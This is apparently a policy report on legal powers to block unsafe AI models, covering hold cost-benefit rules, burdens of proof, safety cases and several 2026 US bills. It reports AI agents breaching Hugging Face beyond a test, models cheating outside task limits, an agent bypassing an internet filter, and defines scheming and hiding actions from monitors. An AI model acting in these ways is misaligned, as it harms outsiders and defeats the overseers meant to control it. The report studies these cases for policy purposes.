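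Suppose attacks succeed in eight of ten runs without a classifier and in none of ten with it. At 95 per cent confidence for each figure, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent with the classifier and as low as 49 per cent without it. The test therefore supports a claim that the classifier cuts successful attacks by nearly half, but a stronger claim would need more runs.

### A rule for deciding on a hold

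The balancing test in *Forester* suggests a simple rule for deciding whether to hold back a model. A hold is justified if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *d* × *c*

where *p* is the probability that releasing the model now leads to serious harm, *r* is the share of that harm the hold would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm, *d* is the number of days held and *c* is the cost of each day's delay. The left side is the harm the authority can expect to prevent, and the right side is what the hold costs.

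As an invented example, suppose the authority wants a 30-day hold that would cost $20 million a day, or $600 million in total, and would prevent half of a $10 billion harm. The hold is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the harm would otherwise happen, is above $600 million divided by $5 billion, or 12 per cent.

| Change to the invented example | Probability needed to justify the hold |
|---|---|
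| None | 12% |
| Harm of $100 billion | 1.2% |
| Harm of $1 billion | No probability is high enough |
| Hold prevents only a tenth of the harm | 60% |

The third row matters for the FRONTIER Act because $1 billion is roughly the Act's threshold for a catastrophe. At these costs, a 30-day hold that prevented half of a $1 billion loss would do more harm than good, even if the loss were otherwise certain. An emergency order covering only a few users or functions might still do more good than harm, since it would cost less per day.

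The last row shows why *r* deserves as much attention as *p*. A hold prevents harm only if someone uses the time, for example to repair a safeguard or to patch the software the model can attack. If the authority has no staff to examine the model, or if a rival model can do the same harm, *r* is close to zero and the hold only postpones the harm.

An authority should also judge every extension separately. Suppose that *p* is 30 per cent and that a 90-day hold would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, while a 30-day hold would prevent half. The 90-day hold would pass the test, because it would prevent $2.4 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1.8 billion. But the extra 60 days would cost $1.2 billion and prevent only another $900 million of expected harm, so the authority would do better to release the model after 30 days.

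The rule treats a one per cent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, though a society can recover from the second much more easily. *R-BED* argues that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand more caution than the rule does, but applying that principle absolutely would prohibit almost anything with a remote chance of disaster. The rule also ignores who bears the losses. The developer and its customers lose the most from delay, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Finally, the rule assigns a monetary value to deaths, which some people reject altogether.

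The rule's biggest practical weakness is that nobody knows *p*. To estimate it from the three successes in ten on AISI's range, an official would have to guess how many people would try such an attack, how often they would get past the safeguards, how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one, and whether defenders would notice in time. Honest experts could easily arrive at estimates as far apart as 2 per cent and 40 per cent. They could still use the rule to find out which guess they disagree about and whether the disagreement affects the decision.

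### The same evidence under two burdens of proof

Suppose a law allowed a model to attack systems outside its task in at most 10 per cent of test runs, and one model did so in three out of ten runs.

If the government must prove with 95 per cent confidence that the model exceeds the limit, it loses, because a model exactly at the limit would do at least this badly about 7 per cent of the time and the standard allows only 5 per cent. The model goes on sale even though its observed rate is three times the limit. If the developer must instead prove that the model is within the limit, it loses and the model stays off the market.

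If all ten runs had been clean, the government would have no case. But the developer would still lose if it bore the burden of proof, because a failure rate of up to 26 per cent would remain plausible. It would have to run the test at least 19 more times.

A developer that must prove its model is safe has a reason to test more. If the government must instead prove the model unsafe, the developer has a reason to test less and share little, unless the law also compels access. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer has the model, the computing power and most of the data.

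The drawback is that some safe models will fail the test. If the law requires 29 clean runs, a model that misbehaves in only 1 per cent of runs, a tenth of the limit, has about a 25 per cent chance of failing. A better-designed rule could require 46 runs and allow misbehaviour in one of them. It would be just as strict towards models at the limit, but the safer model would fail only about 8 per cent of the time.

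The amount of proof needed also depends on the statistical method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way of certifying AI systems, uses Hoeffding's inequality and states that this can greatly overstate the failure rate. If no failures occur, that formula requires about 15,000 runs to show a rate below 1 per cent, compared with 299 under the exact method. Developers might therefore have to abandon models that are safe enough. The framework could also certify some models that exceed the limit, as any standard short of certainty will, and legislators would have to accept this openly.

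Laws rarely express the confidence they require as a number. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show at an administrative hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than proof that something is more likely than not. If courts adopted that meaning, three bad runs in ten might well be enough.

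The timing also favours the government. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, so the model could already be off the market when the hearing began. Once an order became final, a court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges would check whether the official gave a reasoned explanation, without deciding afresh whether the model is dangerous. That burden of proof is sensible for a short emergency, when waiting for better evidence could be disastrous, but it would be too light for a permanent ban.

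### What a safety case would have to show

A developer that bears the burden of proof needs more than test scores to meet it. Other dangerous industries use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain was the first country to formally introduce safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, it required offshore operators to submit them to a regulator.

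For an AI model, the developer would first state exactly which version it claims is safe, with which safeguards and for which users. It would then have to rule out each serious kind of harm by arguing that the model is unable to cause it, that controls would stop it, or that the model is aligned, meaning that it would not try. An inability argument depends on testing that tries hard to elicit the harmful capability, while a control argument depends on attempts to break the controls. An alignment argument needs some way to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

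A safety case from Google DeepMind shows why the exact claim matters. It concludes that a model's scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, could not cause severe harm inside Google. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that this claim does not cover customers, who use the model under different conditions. The safety case also counted harm as severe only above about $1 billion, far more than many customers could tolerate. Although Google DeepMind presented the argument as one about inability, it assumed that people were overseeing the model, which arguably makes it an argument about control. A customer without the same oversight could not rely on it.

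According to the same critique, no known safety case shows that a model's alignment makes it harmless in every setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and finds little guidance on how to use risk analysis in them. Developers also apply different criteria for acceptable risk, so two could submit equally careful cases and reach opposite conclusions about similar models. A regulator would have to set the acceptable level of risk itself.

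A safety case should also be kept up to date for the life of the system. The developer of a hosted model would have to revise it when retraining, a new tool or a newly discovered jailbreak undermined one of its steps. This suits a changing product better than a one-time certificate. A safety case would also help settle disputes like the one over Fable 5, because the regulator could point to the step that had failed and the developer would know what to fix.

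Safety cases can become mere paperwork. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A developer that wants to launch next week has an even stronger motive to assume its system is safe, so the regulator needs people who can rerun the tests and are free to look for the weakest step in the developer's argument.

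## Proposals for a legal power to block

Four bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would let the federal government keep a dangerous AI model off the market or remove it. The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a review before release. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow shutdowns after an incident. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the most advanced work until an agency existed to oversee it. Congress has passed none of them, and any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

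### Earlier proposals for licensing

The idea of licensing powerful AI came partly from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate subcommittee creating an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would give this job to an independent oversight body.

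In December 2024 a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced a bill with a similar idea, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024), the office would have evaluated models for national security risks, and the bill would have prohibited the deployment of risky ones. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

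In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed approval, but the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

### Review before release: the American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind this bill, called Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced his alternative in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican.

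The Commerce Department would write the rules and decide which models they cover, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. The developer of a covered model would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review would be broader than the executive order's cyber benchmark.

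The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

A developer would need another review before deploying a substantially modified model, so the effect of this rule depends heavily on how the Commerce Department defines a substantial modification. A company that made such a change every two months, and got a full 60-day review each time, would almost always have a version waiting for approval. If the definition were narrow, the company could retrain a model in ways that made it more dangerous without another NSA review.

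Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 mentions a penalty for releasing a model without review, or a special appeal process. A developer could probably still challenge a final decision under the general law on federal agencies, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than a 60-day review. A dispute about whether the developer had properly carried out a recommendation would be more difficult, because the deadline seems to apply only to the review.

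### Emergency orders: the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other original sponsors, two from each party. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that the same six members released in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

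The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer could release one without permission, but under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if he found an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the power extends to internal use, the Secretary could in principle stop a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, if he knew about it in time.

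The order could apply to particular users, functions or means of access, or last only until the developer had added a specified safeguard. In the Fable 5 case, such an order would have let the department demand a better classifier without cutting off every foreign user.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order stated otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly retrained version. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

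In the first of two stages, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip the notice by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

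To keep the restriction in place, he would need to issue a final order with written findings. The order would lapse after 90 days unless he renewed it, which would require a new finding on the facts at that time. He would have to lift any order once the developer had met the conditions stated in it.

Developers would have the least protection at the start of the process. The Secretary who issued the provisional order would also decide the hearing, and courts could review that order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse and perhaps never have to defend it before a judge. The order would not have to be published, although Congress would get a copy within three days. For a developer in a close race with its rivals, a 45-day delay could do most of the damage that a longer block would.

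A final order could go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. Anyone who violated an order that bound them could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This provision looks like a response to the export control letter against Fable 5. A future Secretary might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as the needs of foreign military intelligence. But the provision covers actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge could look beyond the stated reason.

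Someone would still have to tell the Secretary about the danger. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier and give it access to their unredacted records. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Verifiers would have some reason to report risks, because they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. Smaller companies would not need a verifier, so the Secretary might learn late about a dangerous model built by one of them.

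The bill would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting rules for catastrophic risk on developers. It specifically bars them from requiring certification or approval for release. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revision that, according to Broadband Breakfast, would displace only state laws that give less protection than the federal one. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders. Obernolte had not agreed to the revision, and Trahan had published only a summary by late November.

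### Shutdown after an incident: the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred".

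Four kinds of incident would count:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model hides a capability, an intention or an action from the systems that monitor it or can shut it down
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control

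Only the item about deaths and damage requires actual harm. Read literally, the others could cover a single AI agent that concealed one forbidden action from its monitor. AISI found in July that every model it tested on cyber tasks sometimes cheated by going outside the limits of the task. If models do the same in ordinary use, Homeland Security could have grounds to act against nearly every leading developer. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the order to be proportionate, so a minor incident should lead to one account being suspended rather than a shutdown.

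Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Hugging Face breach falls outside the bill because it began in an internal test. The government could reply that the test had effectively ended once the agents were running code on another company's machines. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which helps the government, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that ends the exception when a system affects outsiders.

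Coverage also depends on how a company supplies the model. The bill applies to an operator that offers a covered system through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. A developer that only published weights for download might not be covered. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, could change these definitions by rule and would have to update them every year.

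Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users, and would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, the developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where practicable. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

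An order would have no expiry date, which is hard to justify because the FRONTIER Act requires the government to renew its case every 90 days for dangers at least as serious. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

### A ban until there is an agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September 2026. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government created a new agency to protect the public from AI risks. Opponents of AI development could therefore prolong the pause by blocking the law needed to create the agency.

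The main difficulty is the definition of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists among its criteria the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Current models already do some of this; GPT-6.2 Astra consistently broke into AISI's defended network. If meeting one criterion is enough, the bill could prohibit models that companies already sell. If a system must meet all of them, a developer could release a model that was extremely good at cyberattacks as long as it could be switched off.

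Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. It would include criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

### The Senate draft

In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a Senate bill that would let the government block the release of an AI model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) attributes these details to unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks.

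The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Because no text had been published, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would resemble drug approval or an emergency order. The draft does show that support for some power to block extended to the Senate's Republican leadership.

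The table compares the four bills.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident outside testing | Release of superintelligence, or advanced development |
| Who decides | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Congress, by passing the ban |
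| Time limit | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | Pause lasts until the agency exists |
| If the authority is silent | Developer may deploy | Release goes ahead; an existing order lapses | Release goes ahead; an existing order stays in force | Pause continues |
| Penalty | Not reported | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not reported |
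| Appeal | Not reported | Hearing in the department, then district court | Request to the Secretary; federal appeals court | Not reported |
| Status, December 2026 | Before two House committees | Before two House committees; revision under discussion | Before the House Homeland Security Committee | Introduced in both houses |

### One model under three laws

Suppose a large American developer plans to release a new model on 1 March 2027 and first gives the NSA access to it that day. With its safeguards off, the model can break into well-defended company networks, but nobody has been hurt. The table shows the date the model would reach the public under each bill, if that bill were already law and the agencies had written their rules.

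| What the government does | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Intervenes, but finds too little evidence of danger | 31 March, or 30 April with an extension | 8 April | 1 March |
| Finds a weak safeguard that takes two weeks to repair | 14 May | 29 March | 1 March |

In the middle row, the Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requests a hearing the next day. The Secretary takes the full 30 days and concludes on 1 April that the evidence is inadequate. The order lapses a week later.

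In the last row, the NSA uses all 60 days and recommends the repair on 30 April. The Commerce Secretary names the same repair in his order of 1 March, and the developer finishes it on 15 March. The Secretary then takes the full 14 days allowed to lift the order. If he rejected the repair and issued a final order on 1 April, the model would stay off the market until at least 30 June unless he or a court ended the order sooner.

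The FRONTIER Act looks faster here only because the Secretary already knows about the weak safeguard on the day of release. Without the NSA review, which is meant to find such faults, the developer might release the model on 1 March with nobody in government aware of the problem. The developer could also avoid the delay by giving the NSA access by 17 December, while still preparing the launch, which would leave time for both the 60-day review and the repair before 1 March.

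The AI Kill Switch Act would not prevent the model's release on 1 March, whatever the tests show. Suppose that on 20 April a customer asks an agent built on the model to check the customer's own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network instead. Homeland Security could order a shutdown that day if it knew. But the developer would have 15 days, until 5 May, to report the incident, and the agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

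### Proposals in Britain

British proposals have mostly focused on which body should regulate AI, with less detail about triggers and deadlines. The Ada Lovelace Institute previously favoured AISI and the sector regulators but now favours a dedicated regulator. The suggestion in the House of Lords in June would give AISI itself the power to block.

In 2023 and again in 2025, Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators. Bills like this seldom become law without the government's support. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but ministers have said they prefer sector regulators.

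If Parliament gave AISI a power to block, it would have to decide what happens when a developer refuses to submit a model. An American company could release the model everywhere except Britain. British hospitals and banks would then be unable to use it to defend themselves, while attackers abroad could still use it.

### What the developers want

Developers have usually been more willing to accept testing than a government veto. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and argued that Congress should make the rules. Anthropic also had objections, but after amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Altman proposed a licensing agency to senators in 2023, but in May 2025 he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

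Anthropic now accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it uses a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act would meet much of that condition by providing for written reasons, deadlines and a hearing. A provisional order would be less transparent if the government never had to publish it or defend it in court.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and company laptops. Altman soon made the same commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5. Evaluators with this access would probably spot a dangerous model sooner than the NSA, but the commitment does not give them the power to stop its release.

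### What the public wants

The best British evidence on public opinion comes from a survey of about 3,500 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025. In it, 88 per cent said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Few people would object to stopping a product described that way, so the result shows broad support for the principle but does not show whether people would support blocking a model on disputed evidence.

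In Gallup's 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Most also wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. The question about rules didn't mention a power to block, but the answers are more informative because respondents had to weigh safety against speed.

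The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults later that year. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Their position is closest to the Sanders and Casar bill, though people who agree with a general statement might not accept a pause on products they already use.

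In an exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Politicians will notice that figure, but it is little evidence of what voters think about blocking models. The question combined two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

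### What the new Congress changes

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. If he has to reintroduce it, he will have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to examine serious AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

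The FRONTIER Act's prospects depend partly on how it treats state law. Lieu would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules, as the original version does in some areas. Trahan's revision would remove that objection but might lose Obernolte's support. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would be 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. President Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, so a power to block would probably require either his agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

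The House may also argue about which committee should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. If Congress cannot agree on a power to block, it could still pass the House Science Committee (2026) bill, which would write CAISI into law. Under that bill, developers would submit models for evaluation only by voluntary agreement.

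## The argument for a power to block, premise by premise

The argument that a government should be able to block an unsafe AI model has five premises:

1. Some releases could cause severe harm to people other than the developer and its customers.
2. Correction after release can come too late.
3. A competent authority can identify enough of the dangerous releases beforehand.
4. Developers will not reliably hold back by themselves.
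5. A legal power to block would prevent more harm than it caused.

Anthropic comes close to endorsing all five premises. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. OpenAI had proposed an evaluator eight days earlier, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, that evaluator would have had no power to block a deployment. So the two companies disagreed about the remedy, though they have much the same knowledge of the technology.

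### Severe harm to outsiders

A developer earns money from its customers, but it bears little of the harm if someone uses its model to attack a hospital that isn't a customer. Without regulation, it may release a model that does society more harm than good. Governments regulate pollution for the same reason.

The evidence of possible harm is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company's framework also covers biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. In an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats cyber risk as already present. He believes biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may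 not be far behind.

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face copied private code but injured nobody. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Others doubt the motives of people who warn of catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

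The premise is only that severe harm could happen, and Trump's own administration has acted as though it could. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the June order against Anthropic's models as a way to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon", according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Someone can consistently take hacking seriously and dismiss a machine takeover, but this means the two sides mostly agree about cyberattacks and mostly disagree about loss of control. A law that covered both would have much better evidence for its provisions on cyberattacks than for those on loss of control.

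### When correction comes too late

American regulation has often followed disasters. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the government created the FAA in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress reformed banking only after the 2008 crisis. Aviation recovered and became much safer. Mark and Scher doubt that society could recover in the same way from an AI system more intelligent than people.

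A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than an airliner, though, and a regulator that waits will know more. Amodei discusses a version of this problem called the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take.

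Correction comes too late if the harm spreads faster than people can notice the problem, decide what to do, and put the decision into effect. With a hosted model, deciding and acting can be quick, as they were for Fable 5. Noticing can take longer. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended, and an attack on a power grid could do most of its damage in less time. Switching off a model also doesn't retrieve stolen data or erase instructions that someone has already saved. If the developer has published the weights, the decision may never take full effect.

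The premise therefore holds only for some harms. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice does its damage gradually, so a regulator can usually correct it after complaints. But a model that helps someone release a pathogen may do its damage in a single incident, before a regulator can respond.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI models, thinks even the FRONTIER Act would not let the government act early enough. It wants the government to have the power to make companies close known gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The verifiers Fathom favours would have more influence under such a system, but its point is a good one, because an official who has to wait for an emergency will often have only drastic remedies left.

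A delay also helps more against some dangers than others. In a month, software companies can repair many of the flaws a new model has found. Building a national system for detecting new diseases takes longer. Anthropic says the most important biological defences take years to build, so a short hold would do much less to protect people from a biological attack.

### Identifying dangerous models in advance

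For decades, governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. She notes that export rules have long contained public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. A similar threshold for AI would at least let developers know which models need a review.

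Deciding which of those models are dangerous is harder. Amodei himself mentions the objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The tests have serious limits, and the institutions to run them are immature. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime would need, including definitions of its thresholds, had yet to be developed.

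The problem is worse when dangerous models are rare. As an invented example, suppose an authority screens 50 new models, one of which is dangerous. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 0.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so only about one in seven flagged models will be dangerous. Now suppose the authority tests only models it already has a specific reason to suspect, and ten of 50 are dangerous. The same tests will flag eight dangerous models and four safe ones, so two-thirds of the flagged models will be dangerous.

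An authority that acts on particular evidence can therefore use tests that would be too crude for screening every release. Screening with such tests could still be worthwhile if a false alarm delayed the developer by only a few weeks, but not if it meant an indefinite ban.

One option in Anthropic's framework would avoid asking officials to judge the danger themselves. The agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

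- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the independent evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place

Officials could check the first three without knowing much about AI. The last relies on someone else's judgement, and the agency could do nothing if the developer and its evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe. Developers would also have a reason to look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would help once there were enough good ones.

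Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed gathering more evidence first. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying their most powerful models, and the department would use what it learned to plan a permanent system of oversight. Lawmakers need much less confidence in a test to make developers take it than to make them pass it.

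Regulators can probably identify some glaring cases now, such as a safeguard that fails within hours or an agent that repeatedly attacks bystanders. That is enough to justify intervening in those cases, but much less than they would need to certify that all the other models are safe.

### Whether developers will hold back

OpenAI provided the best evidence in 2026 that developers will sometimes stop by themselves. That summer it paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most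 capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company had strong commercial reasons to release it.

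Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company removed this unconditional pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a serious argument, because if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. But the new policy allows the company to continue when competition is closest, which is also when it has the strongest reason to cut corners.

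An official told Axios that Anthropic had also resisted a direct request from the administration that June to pause the release of its newest models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic may have been right that the jailbreak was minor, but a government that relied on voluntary restraint would have had no other option once the company refused.

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is weak evidence of voluntary restraint, because the government had asked for it and Sam Altman had already seen what happened to Anthropic. According to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly called Altman and warned him not to release the model without approval.

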